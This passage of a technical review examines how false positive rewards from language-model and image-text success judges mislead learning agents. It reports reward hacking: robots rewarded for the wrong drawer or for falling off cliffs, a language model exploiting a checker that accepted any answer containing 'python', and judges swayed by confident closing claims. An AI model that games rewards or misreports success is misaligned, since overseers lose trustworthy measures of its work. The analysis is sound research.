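Colas and colleagues then used the exact rules to search all the stored sequences for ones that achieved each goal. With these matches, the full version of LMA3 scored 98% and the variants between 96% and 99%, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the 69 goals from the start. The agents had therefore performed almost all of the right actions at some point, but had not always stored them under the right description.

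Colas and colleagues attribute the gap to omissions, in which ChatGPT left out an achievement and described other things the agent had done. False successes could also produce the gap if a short, wrong action sequence had replaced the right one under one description while the right one remained under another. Checking the original entries with the exact rules would distinguish the two explanations, because a missing entry is an omission and an entry that fails the rule is a false success.

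Neither evaluation gives an error rate for impossible goals. All 69 hand-written goals are achievable, and in the self-judged test, an impossible goal that ChatGPT accepted would raise the score.

### Later checks in text worlds

The closest later measurement is in *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model, to list the goals an agent had achieved in ALFWorld, a text world of household tasks. They checked 200 of the resulting examples by hand and found 180 correct, so 10% of the credited successes were false (95% interval about 7% to 15%). This is comparable to the 7% of LMA3's reported successes that were false, not to its 9% false positive rate.

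In one of the errors, the agent cooled a tomato with the fridge but never put the tomato inside, and the model credited it with "put a cool tomato in fridge". *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges can also be misled on assigned tasks, where they seem to respond to an agent's confident closing language instead of checking what changed.

Li and colleagues' agent learned well despite the false labels. Its success rate in unfamiliar rooms rose from 78% to 98% when they added the relabelled examples to its training. The training also included correct demonstrations. The program kept only the 100 most recent relabelled examples and added new ones from 18 trajectories at each step, so a false success would usually disappear within a few steps, while in LMA3 it could last until the end of training.

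ALFWorld's goals follow six fixed templates, so the model had little opportunity to credit the agent with achieving nonsensical goals. Li and colleagues also ran experiments on PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting benchmark, but left out its impossible tasks. Including them would not have tested the model's judgement of success, because the program read the crafted item directly from the game's text.

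Checks on agents that set their own goals from scratch have been less systematic. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) studied one such agent, but only qualitatively. Cloos and colleagues describe one of the island agents, which had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon". It later reviewed the evidence and found that the cycles had been too fast for real catches and that it had been recapturing the cube before the cube could fly. The agent cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

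## Image-text similarity as reward in games

LMA3's judge reads a written record of what the agent did. Many games supply only images, so the reward has to come from comparing an image with a sentence. By 2024, a common tool for this was CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns an image and a sentence into vectors of the same length, and its training makes the vectors of matching pairs more similar. The reward is the cosine similarity between the vector for the agent's recent images, τ, and the vector for its instruction, l.

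ELLM uses the same measure but compares a goal with a caption of something the agent actually did. Without that caption, every instruction gets a similarity score in every state, even an impossible one.

### Red pills and blue pills

"Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their vectors are likely to be close, although the two actions lead to very different states. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give this example in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* and call the problem "state entanglement".

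As an invented example, suppose each sentence's vector has length 1 and combines a part for taking a pill, of length 0.9, with a part for the colour, of length 0.44. Suppose also that the parts for different colours are at right angles. If the images of an agent taking the red pill match "take the red pill" perfectly, their similarity is 1 with that sentence and 0.81 with "take the blue pill". An agent told to take the blue pill would then earn 81% of the full reward for taking the red one. If the instruction were "take the green pill" and there were no green pill, taking either the red or the blue pill would earn 0.81, and the agent could not earn more.

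Similarity scores also tend not to reflect the order of events or whether part of the goal is missing. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn a high reward as soon as it has the tool.

Huang and colleagues tested for both problems in three games. Crafter is the Minecraft-like game from the ELLM experiments. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari platform game in which rewards are very rare, and the researchers wrote 97 instructions for it. In their Minigrid task, the agent walks through a grid of rooms and touches objects in a given order. The agent worked through a fixed list of instructions, one at a time. One reward model, Pixl2R, compared the instruction with the latest frame only, and another, ELLM-, compared it with a series of frames. (Despite its name, ELLM- has neither ELLM's suggested goals nor its captions.)

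They fine-tuned CLIP on recordings of experts playing these games, then altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions so that they no longer matched.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Negated instruction | "Do not climb the ladder", with a recording of the agent climbing it |
| Reversed recording | "Climb the ladder", with the recording played backwards |
| Swapped order | Instructions for two tasks, with the second task performed first |
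| Truncated recording | Instructions for two tasks, with only the first performed |

All of these pairs should have scored low, but they scored high in all three games. The fine-tuning had even used similar altered pairs as negative examples.

None of the altered instructions was impossible. But swapping one noun to make a goal impossible changes the sentence no more than adding "do not" does, so there is little reason to expect impossible goals to score lower.

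Work since these 2024 models has made some progress on order. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025) trains the vectors to change smoothly and in sequence as an action unfolds. The resulting similarity rewards moved in opposite directions for contrasting actions, though the test with two consecutive actions covered only three video clips.

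### Rewards for falling off cliffs

A map of rewards in Montezuma's Revenge showed that agents earned them over large areas, not just at the places the instructions described, and even for falling off cliffs. For the other two games, Huang and colleagues counted the steps between each reward and the moment the agent reached the goal. Many rewards came too early, so they were false positives. In Minigrid, many successes also went unrewarded, probably because its abstract shapes look very different from the photographs CLIP was trained on.

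In all three games, agents with either similarity reward scored lower than agents with the same learning algorithm and no instruction reward. Some of the loss in Crafter came from the fixed list of instructions, which didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked. Following the list would have been a handicap even with perfect rewards.

Ordinary accuracy figures gave little warning of this. On test recordings from Crafter, one of the models had a precision of 0.98, so only 2% of its reported successes were false. As with the scores for IMAGINE's classifier, this figure doesn't cover the states that a learning agent visits. (The published figures also need some caution. The F1 for that model is 0.85, but its precision and recall would give 0.98.)

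### False rewards and missing rewards

The 2019 experiment by Lin and colleagues compared the effects of false positive and false negative rewards by adding them on purpose. A simulated robot arm learned to move to a target position, with rewards computed from its exact coordinates. In some runs, the researchers gave each failure a fixed chance of earning a success reward, and in others they gave each success a fixed chance of being scored as a failure. The agent still learned with a very high false negative rate, but its performance dropped sharply as the false positive rate rose.

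Equal rates do not mean equal numbers of errors, though. If 2% of states are successes, a 10% false positive rate produces 98 false successes per 1,000 states, while a 10% false negative rate hides only 2 of the 20 real ones. (Hindsight relabelling raises the share of successes in training, so the imbalance in the experiment was probably smaller.)

Lin and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a false reward draws the agent back to the wrong state, while a missing reward does less harm because the agent can still find another successful state that gives a reward. This explanation fits errors that recur in the same place, but they flipped rewards at random in their experiment.

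They concluded that false positives should be eliminated completely. For goals given as images, they rewarded the agent only when its current image was identical to the goal image. That almost never happens by chance, so they relied on hindsight relabelling. Agents trained this way did nearly as well as agents trained with true rewards, while agents rewarded for similarity between learned image vectors exploited states that scored well without reaching the goal. The method does not carry over to goals given as sentences, because an image the agent has reached doesn't come with a sentence that describes it.

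Huang and colleagues tested errors in fixed places, using a simulated reward model with access to the internal state of Montezuma's Revenge. One version left out some of the rewards for completing instructions. The other gave all of them but added a small reward, once per location, across a set percentage of the map. The added rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did. However, the two error rates are not comparable, because one is a percentage of rewarded states and the other is a percentage of the map's area.

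Another comparison used three rooms of the game, with the exit door as the goal. Some agents also received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The area under the reward curve is larger when an agent learns sooner.

| Rewards added to the game's own | Area under the reward curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | all runs failed | 0% |
| Correct instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
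| Exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Bonus and correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Bonus and instruction rewards, with false ones near the targets | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Bonus and instruction rewards, paid in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

In the last row, agents kept pursuing the reward for the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it. They could follow the instruction, but doing so was useless until they had the key.

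Huang and colleagues count agents with only an exploration bonus as having 100% false negatives, because they received no instruction rewards. These agents did far better than those with false rewards, so the researchers conclude that false positives are worse. That conclusion is fair for agents with another source of reward. In this test, the bonus alone was enough to solve the task, so missing instruction rewards did little harm. Without the bonus, agents always failed when they had no instruction rewards and always succeeded when the rewards were correct. An agent like IMAGINE gets all its rewards from its classifier, so it would have nothing to learn from if the classifier missed every success.

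More recent evidence comes mainly from language models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks used to train them. Their main finding is that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. If errors are random, with false positive rate ρ⁺ and false negative rate ρ⁻, the average reward for an answer whose correct reward is r* is

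ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

The first term is the same for every answer, so it favours none of them. The factor in brackets shrinks the difference between right and wrong answers, which slows learning. Both kinds of error shrink this difference equally, but false positives still do slightly more harm. In one of the surveyed experiments, with the factor at 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

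The difference is much larger when a model can learn to trigger the false positives. In another surveyed experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Accuracy did not collapse this way when a false positive occurred only half the time its trigger appeared. False negatives can also do lasting damage if they affect a whole type of problem.

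For an impossible goal, r* is always 0, so the average reward is ρ⁺. Random errors give the agent no reason to prefer one behaviour to another. But if the errors depend on what the agent does, as they do when the reward is image-text similarity, the agent can learn to produce them.

### The argument from pessimism

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let V*(s) be the reward an ideal agent would still collect from state s. The game gives a reward of 1 at the final goal, and each step of delay multiplies the value by a discount factor γ, so a state n steps away has value γⁿ. Instruction rewards give an estimate h(s) of this value, since an agent that has completed more instructions should be nearer the goal.

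Suppose an agent gets credit for climbing a ladder it hasn't climbed. The estimated distance to the goal is 5 steps, but the agent has to go back to the ladder, so the real distance is 25. With γ = 0.95, the estimated value is 0.77 and the true value is 0.28.

An estimate is "pessimistic" if it satisfies this condition in every state:

max_a [ r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] ] ≥ h(s)

Here a is an action and s′ is the state it leads to. The condition means that the estimate for a state is never higher than the best action's immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. A single overestimate can violate this condition. If h(s) is higher than V*(s) but h is no higher than V* in all the next states, the left side is at most V*(s) and therefore less than h(s).

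Pessimism matters because of an existing bound on how far a policy trained with such estimates can fall short of the ideal policy. One part of the bound adds up the underestimates along the ideal agent's path, and another adds up the overestimates along the learning agent's path. If h is pessimistic, the second part is never above zero. Otherwise it can become very large, because the agent may seek out states whose value h overestimates.

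The argument is simpler when the goal itself is impossible, because V* is then 0 everywhere. There are no successes to miss, and every positive estimate is an overestimate. The condition must also fail in the state with the highest estimate, because the left side there is at most γh(s), which is less than h(s).

For possible goals, the argument is weaker than it looks because it compares upper bounds, and a higher bound allows a worse result without making one likely. Missing rewards also raise the first part of the bound, though never above its level with no instruction rewards.

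The argument also assumes that the state of the game shows whether the agent has followed an instruction. This holds for "grab the key" but not for "turn off the machine before you repair it", which depends on the order of past events.

A separate part of the theory, which explains why instructions help, assumes that they describe a fairly direct route to the goal. This assumption failed in Montezuma's Revenge, where the instructions led agents down a ladder and over a conveyor belt, while agents with only an exploration bonus found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope. As a result, agents learned more slowly from correct instruction rewards alone than from the bonus.

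The researchers acknowledge that their long tasks with very few rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives. Rewarding partial success can sometimes help an agent explore.

### BiMI

The remedy they propose is BiMI, short for "binary mutual information":

r(τ, l) = max( 1[p(l | τ) ≥ q̂] − p(l), 0 )

The similarity score is p(l | τ), and the bracket equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold q̂ and 0 otherwise. The term p(l) is the share of steps on which the score reached the threshold during the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" passes on 40% of steps, the reward for it is 0.6, and if it passes on every step, the reward is 0.

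BiMI gives one reward per instruction and then moves on to the next. The original reward models gave rewards at every step until the total for an instruction reached 2.0, so an agent could collect many small rewards without completing anything.

To set the threshold, the researchers score a set of recordings that match their instructions and choose q̂ so that about 90% of them pass. Read literally, their pseudocode would let only about 10% pass, but the published recall of over 94% matches the written description. This threshold limits false negatives but not false positives, even though the method was designed to reduce false positives. The number of false successes that pass depends on their scores, and the altered pairs had scored high.

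An impossible goal has no matching recordings, so its threshold has to come from other goals. The p(l) term helps if the false successes are frequent. It has little effect on a false success that the agent triggers briefly in each episode, because passing on one step in 500 incurs a penalty of only 0.002.

The next table gives the scores for Pixl2R. Each score combines an agent's success rates on the subtasks, so scores are comparable within a game but not between games.

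| Rewards added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity with threshold, paid once | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Exploration bonus and BiMI | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Using a threshold and giving the reward only once raised scores by an average of 36.5% over plain similarity across both reward models and all three games. Almost all of this gain came from Minigrid, and the average for the other two games was under 4%. The p(l) term added another 23% in Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid. It lowered the score in Crafter, because the term reduces the reward for frequent successes and the agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive.

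BiMI reduced the share of false positives, and agents received very little reward for falling off cliffs. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from more accurate rewards and how much from giving the reward only once. Combining BiMI with an exploration bonus worked much better than the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge, about the same in Minigrid, and much worse in Crafter.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, write that BiMI "has not effectively solved the false positive problem", but they don't include BiMI in their experiments. Their own method for robot tasks sets the threshold from scores in the first 10,000 steps of training, when the agent is mostly failing. This limits how often ordinary failures earn a reward. The method needs no examples of success to set the threshold, so in principle it would work for an impossible goal, but the threshold could still miss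 false successes that the agent discovers later. Removing the threshold made learning slower and less stable, and performance collapsed on a button-pressing task.

### The instruction "None"

In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested similarity rewards on ten simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The rewards capture roughly what an instruction is about but miss the details, so the researchers call them "fuzzy". In one task, the robot arm moved to where it would have been after opening a door but never touched the handle.

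Agents with only similarity rewards did not succeed at any of the ten tasks. Agents with only a true reward for finishing the task had an average success rate of 37%. Adding similarity rewards to the true ones lowered this to 28%.

FuRL attaches two small networks to the similarity model and trains them so that images from successful attempts score higher than images from failures. A second agent, trained only on true rewards, takes turns controlling the robot, which helps when the first agent gets stuck. With these additions, the average success rate was 76%.

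Fu and colleagues also replaced the instruction with the word "None" in two of the tasks. This comes closest to testing a meaningless instruction with a similarity reward. Agents given "None" usually did poorly, while a detailed instruction such as "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" could speed up learning.

The word "None" describes nothing the robot could do, but it still has a vector, so every image has some similarity to it. Fu and colleagues suggest that misleading instructions produce inaccurate rewards that trap the agent. The experiment doesn't show how readily an agent pursues a meaningless goal, because the task was possible and a true reward was still available. FuRL's training could correct the problem after the first success, since its small networks can learn to match the vector for "None" to images of an open drawer.

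### When similarity rewards worked

A year earlier, a Google DeepMind team had reported a much better result in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja et al., 2023). The team trained agents using only rewards from CLIP models that had not been fine-tuned on the environments. In Playhouse, a simulated home, the agents had to find objects, lift them or place them near each other. On a simulated Android phone, they had to open apps. As the CLIP reward rose, so did the true success measure, which the agents never saw. The CLIP reward was consistently somewhat inaccurate, but the team saw no reward hacking "within the training budget", meaning that true success never fell while the CLIP reward kept rising.

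Their reward does not use the similarity score directly. It compares the score for the current goal, l, with the scores for a list of other goals, l′:

p(o, l) = exp(sim(o, l) / T) / Σ_l′ exp(sim(o, l′) / T)

Here o is the current image, T is a constant called the temperature, and the sum includes the current goal. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

The comparison largely removes the pill problem. In an invented example, an image of the agent lifting a red ball has a similarity of 0.30 with "lift the red ball" and 0.29 with "lift the blue ball". With T = 0.01 and only these two goals on the list, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. A threshold of 50% would reward the agent if its goal were to lift the red ball, but not if its goal were to lift the blue one.

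The episode also ended as soon as the agent received a reward, so it couldn't keep collecting rewards from one false success. Most of the goals were visible in a single image, which avoided the ordering problems seen in Montezuma's Revenge. Larger models gave more accurate rewards, and agents trained with them did better.

Every goal on the list was known to be achievable, so the agent always had a real success to find, and the goals used for comparison described things that could appear in an image. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about impossible goals. If the current goal were "lift the red blue ball", an agent lifting the red ball would probably get no reward as long as "lift the red ball" was on the list, because that goal would fit the image better. If that goal wasn't on the list, the impossible goal might be the closest match and pass the threshold. The probabilities always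 add up to 1, so the formula cannot indicate that none of the goals fits.

Baumli and colleagues suggest that future work could use a language model to write the comparison goals. For an impossible goal, the most useful comparison goals would describe what the agent is likely to do instead.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Many newer systems train or prompt a vision-language model to judge success instead of comparing vectors, but they still produce false positives. *RoboReward*, for example, found that a model built for robotics gave the highest score for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the robot was still holding the toy in the air. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on such a model's judgements collected high rewards without ever completing the task.

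*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model trained to score robot videos. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer by mistake rose by 10.9 points. Training on true rewards raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed how often the robot opened the wrong drawer. On a real robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of attempts, compared with 10% for the policies trained on true rewards.

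Robometer scored wrong drawers slightly lower than successes. Before training, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and about 0.18 for other failures, most of which achieved little. The average over all attempts was 0.32. Luo and colleagues show that light training makes an outcome more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Successes and wrong drawers both scored far above 0.32, so both became more common and the other failures became less common.

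This rule explains why a rising success rate doesn't rule out false rewards. It also suggests that a robot given an impossible goal would learn to do something else. If the middle drawer were locked and the scores stayed the same, the remaining attempts would average about 0.25. Opening the upper drawer would still score 0.61, so the robot would learn to do that.

In all nine main experiments, the rule correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, using only attempts from before training. In one version of a stacking task, where the robot had to choose between two cubes, the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. A smaller set of experiments used a simpler form of training, and wrong-object failures increased in 11 of those 20 runs, including some that used LIV, the image-text similarity model that FuRL builds on.

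Someone has to label attempts at a possible goal as successes or failures before applying the rule. When a goal is known to be impossible, every attempt is a failure, so looking at the highest-scoring attempts is enough to see what the agent is likely to learn.

Luo and colleagues also corrected the reward in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and scores the new images. The upper drawer then appears closed again, and the average score for opening it falls from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on the corrected reward raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by only 1.9. This correction might also help when an instruction names an absent object, because the program would put everything back and the images would show an undisturbed scene. It would not help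 with "grow the lamp", because the instruction names the lamp, so the program would leave it where the agent put it.

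## Robot reward models trained to say no

The correction for wrong drawers requires a simulator that can put objects back and redraw the scene. Developers of robot reward models more often use a simpler remedy, either adding failures to the training data or requiring a higher score before a trajectory counts as a success.

### Negatives from the agent's own attempts

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes an early form of the first remedy. Its method, AGILE, trains a reward classifier and a policy together. The agent moves coloured blocks around a small grid, following instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square.

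1. The agent receives an instruction and acts for 30 steps.
2. At each step, the classifier estimates the probability that the current state satisfies the instruction. The agent earns a reward if this exceeds 0.5.
3. The program stores the states the agent visited, together with the instruction, in a buffer.
4. The classifier trains on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The positives come from a fixed collection of instructions with matching goal states, and the negatives come from the buffer.

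Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a red circle two squares above the blue one. The agent learns to put the circle there, and such states fill the buffer. The classifier then trains on them as failures until it scores them below 0.5. IMAGINE's classifier never gets such negative examples for an imagined goal.

As a side effect, real successes also enter the buffer labeled as failures. If a state makes up a share p of the positives and a share n of the negatives, the best possible classifier outputs p / (p + n). Suppose the agent gets very good at one correct arrangement, which makes up 1% of the positives but 5% of the buffer. The classifier's output for that arrangement falls to 0.17, and the agent stops getting a reward for reaching it.

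To limit this, Bahdanau and colleagues sort each batch of stored states by the classifier's score and discard the highest-scoring ones, which are the most likely to be real successes. The best setting discarded 75% of the batch. Such a high percentage makes sense because the agent earns a reward for every step it spends in a goal state, so a skilled agent should get there quickly and stay. If it arrives after ten of the 30 steps, two thirds of the states it visits are successes. Discarding fewer states made training start faster, but performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

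With the 75% setting, agents succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. False positives were at 20% to 50% during the first 20 million steps, while false negatives stayed below 3%. These figures seem to be shares of the rewards, not rates as defined earlier. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the early false positives may have helped by giving the agent easier targets at first. This is compatible with the harm that Lin and colleagues measured, because their false rewards continued throughout training, while AGILE's mostly disappeared as the classifier improved.

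But the filter weakens the correction. A false positive has a high score by definition, so the program is likely to discard it along with the real successes. The classifier must learn from similar states with lower scores instead, which was enough for the goals in these experiments. For an impossible goal, there are no real successes to mislabel, so every discarded state would have been a correct negative example.

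Bahdanau and colleagues also tested AGILE on instructions without any examples. They held out 10% of the 990 instructions, and agents succeeded on them as often as on the others. But the program that set up each scene always included the objects named in the instruction, so no instruction was impossible because an object was missing. In another experiment, they made red squares immovable, which left "almost all" of the affected cases possible. They don't report separate results for the few impossible cases.

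### Videos with the wrong instruction

AGILE needs a running agent to supply its negative examples, and real robots are slow and expensive to run. Large collections of robot videos already exist, but they consist mostly of successful demonstrations. An easy way to turn a success into a failure is to pair the video with an instruction for a different task.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a reward model R on such pairs. It takes the frames of a video up to frame t, together with an instruction z, and outputs a progress score between 0 and 1. If the video matches the instruction and has T frames, the target rises evenly as t/T. For an unrelated video o′, the target is 0 throughout. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors:

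Σ (R(o₁…ₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σ R(o′₁…ₜ, z)²

Each training sample has a 20% chance of being a mismatched pair. The program also plays parts of many videos backwards, so a robot that has just grasped a cup seems to drop it, and the target value decreases to match.

Zhang and colleagues scored every combination of video and instruction from 17 unseen tasks in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot tasks. ReWiND separated matching from mismatched pairs more clearly than the other models, but they present this as a colour chart without error rates. When they removed the rewinding, which simulates failures at the right task, the model became worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at unseen tasks, and the rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. They did not measure the benefit of the mismatched pairs, which show successes at the wrong task, because they did not train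 a version without them.

ReWiND's policies had another protection against false rewards. In the Meta-World experiments, a separate success signal gave the agent a bonus of 200 for completing the task. Progress rewards were at most 1 per step and episodes lasted at most 128 steps, so false progress could never earn as much as completing the task. If the goal is impossible, the agent never receives the bonus and can learn only from the progress rewards.

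Zhai, Zhang and colleagues used fewer mismatched pairs in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their model, VLAC, compares two images and outputs how much closer the second is to the goal. For 5% of the image pairs, they replaced the description with one from another trajectory and set the target output to 0.

Zhai and colleagues' main test of failures used correct task descriptions. It measured how consistently predicted progress rose with time and fell when the video ran backwards. The score was 0.89 for successful videos and 0.44 for failed ones. On RoboNet, a set of videos without task descriptions, the score was 0, which they take as evidence that VLAC relies on the description. Neither result shows how often VLAC rewards progress towards a mismatched goal.

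### What the negatives changed

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) did train reward models with and without such negatives. To make the negatives, the researchers had a vision-language model describe each successful video and a language model propose other instructions that the same video would fulfil only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove scores 1 out of 5 for "clean the pot on the stove". It gets a partial score for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper. The researchers also cut successful videos short to produce unfinished attempts.

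The table gives the average distance between the model's score and the correct one, on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | All test videos | Real robot evaluations only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Changing the instructions cut the overall error from 1.450 to 1.075, and adding the shortened videos cut it to 0.845. This error counts scores that are too low as well as too high, so it is not a false positive rate. But without the added negatives, every demonstration in the training data had a score of 5, so most of the extra error probably came from scores that were too high.

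The gain is less impressive given the last column, where the added negatives made almost no difference. That column covers 1,000 videos of robots attempting tasks, scored by people. All three versions had trained on natural failures from the same source. Most of the other test failures came from the procedure that produced the training negatives, so the model may have learned to recognise that particular kind of failure.

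A larger version of the model, trained on all the negatives, worked fairly well as a reward for real robots. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person gave the rewards. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% with a person's rewards. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model that Lee and colleagues did not train further, success on the two tasks reached only 10% and 45%.

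Real failures can help a model already trained on many other failures. Robometer, the model that rewarded robots for opening the wrong drawer, was trained on both successful and failed attempts. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) used it to train a robot to stack cups. Robometer predicted about 50% progress before the robot had moved a cup, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training on these scores lowered the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

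They then fine-tuned Robometer on failures from the tasks in question, and compared four ways of collecting them:

- guiding the robot arm through a mistake by hand
- recording the policy's own attempts
- filming a person making mistakes
- generating failures in a simulated copy of the scene

Average success over three tasks was 40% with the original model and between 60% and 73% with the fine-tuned ones. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best result, but methods that took less work came close, and with 20 trials per task the differences among all these methods could easily be chance. The robot experiments didn't include a model fine-tuned only on successes, so part of the gain may come from training on the tasks at all. A person also labelled each attempt as a success or failure during training, which would have limited the effect of false rewards.

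Accuracy on recorded videos only roughly predicted how well a reward worked. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the two in simulation. But on Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' pouring task, the model fine-tuned on simulated failures gave their example of a failed attempt nearly the same scores as the original model did, while the robot trained with it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 35% with the original.

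### Mismatched goals and impossible goals

None of these systems was evaluated with a test designed around impossible goals. RoboReward's pipeline removes many such goals, because its final check keeps only instructions that are coherent and grounded in the video. That check would reject "Lift the red blue ball" and probably also an instruction that names an absent object.

ReWiND's random pairing produces some goals that are impossible in the scene. Each Meta-World task has its own objects, so a video of a robot pressing a button on a coffee machine may be paired with "close the door" even though the scene contains no door. But the robot in the video isn't trying to close a door, so the model can reject the pair from the movement alone. An agent trained on the model's rewards would search for whatever scores highest for closing a door, perhaps pushing the side of the coffee machine. That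 attempt is harder to reject, and the random pairs contain few examples like it.

*Leap-VLA* (2026) comes closer to the impossible case, with 240 training episodes in which the instruction names something missing from the scene, but it uses them to train a robot's policy, not a reward model. It argues that a policy trained only on successful demonstrations never has to determine whether an instruction can be carried out, and the same argument applies to reward models.

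Random pairing can also create false negatives. A video of a robot putting a mug on a dish might be paired with "place the cup on the plate" and given a target of 0, which is the same kind of error as AGILE's mislabelled successes. *CounterAlign* (2026) removes negatives that are too similar to the true instruction and treats some relabelled samples as unlabelled instead of as failures. This makes the labels more reliable, but it may also remove useful near misses such as "put the cup beside the plate", which is very similar to the true instruction but doesn't match the video.

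### A higher threshold for "yes"

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, combined real failures with a stricter threshold. Their robot practised partly in videos generated by a world model. A vision-language model picked out the videos it judged successful, and the policy then learned to imitate them. A false positive therefore trains the policy to imitate a failure.

The world model itself produced false successes. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions in it and checked whether each interaction with an object ended as it had in reality. After training on expert demonstrations, the world model showed a success in 11 of 20 cases where the real robot had failed. After they added the robot's own attempts, including failures, to the training data, it did so in 1 of 20. It also reproduced slightly fewer real successes, 26 of 30 instead of 28. These figures directly count false successes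 in predicted outcomes, not in judgements of success.

To judge the videos, they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on labelled robot attempts. When they asked it directly whether the robot had completed the task, it answered "yes" too often, so they accepted a video only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared the two methods on 40 trajectories they had labelled by hand.

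| | Direct answer: success | Direct answer: failure | Threshold of 0.8: success | Threshold of 0.8: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal achieved (22) | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Goal not achieved (18) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The 0.8 threshold removed six of the eight false positives but missed five more successes. The false positive rate fell from 44% to 11%, and recall fell from 68% to 45%. Both false positive rates are uncertain because they are based on only 18 failures. Their 95% intervals are about 25% to 66% and about 3% to 33%. If Guo and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at these 40 trajectories, it would tend to do worse on new ones.

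Missing more than half of the successes is acceptable in VLAW because the world model can generate more videos. An agent like IMAGINE would learn more slowly if it missed as many, and it might not learn a goal at all if the missed successes were all of one kind.

The threshold raised precision from 65% to 83%, but precision would be lower on harder tasks. Before this training, the robot drew a circle successfully in 22% of attempts. If its imagined attempts succeeded equally often and the error rates stayed the same, direct answers would accept 150 real successes and about 347 failures per 1,000 attempts. The threshold would accept 100 real successes and about 87 failures, so nearly half of the accepted videos would still be failures. If the goal were impossible, the threshold would accept about 111 failures per 1,000 attempts at the same error rate.

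The robot's average success rate over five kinds of task still rose from 46% to 87% after two rounds, compared with 75% for a robot that imitated only its real successes. People had labelled those real successes, which remained in the training data alongside the imagined ones. Guo and colleagues didn't train a policy on videos selected by direct answers, so it is unknown how much the threshold contributed to this gain.

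### Calibration

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Among trajectories to which it assigns a probability of about 0.8, about 80% should be real successes. If only half are, the model is overconfident.

VLAW's two tables allow a rough check, assuming that a direct "yes" means a probability above 0.5.

| Probability of "yes" | Trajectories | Real successes | Share |
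|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Below 0.5 | 17 | 7 | 41% |

The share in the top row is about right, though a calibrated model would average somewhat higher if many of those probabilities were close to 1. In the middle row, the share should be between 50% and 80%, so the model may be a little overconfident there, but the numbers are too small to be sure. The threshold may have helped because a hesitant "yes" was hardly more likely to be a real success than a "no".

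Calibration is averaged over all the goals in a test set, so it can hide errors on impossible ones. For example, a model might assign a 0.9 probability of success to each of 100 trajectories. Ninety are successful attempts at familiar goals, and the other ten are attempts at impossible goals. The model is perfectly calibrated on this set because 90% of the trajectories succeeded, even though it gave every attempt at an impossible goal a 90% chance of success.

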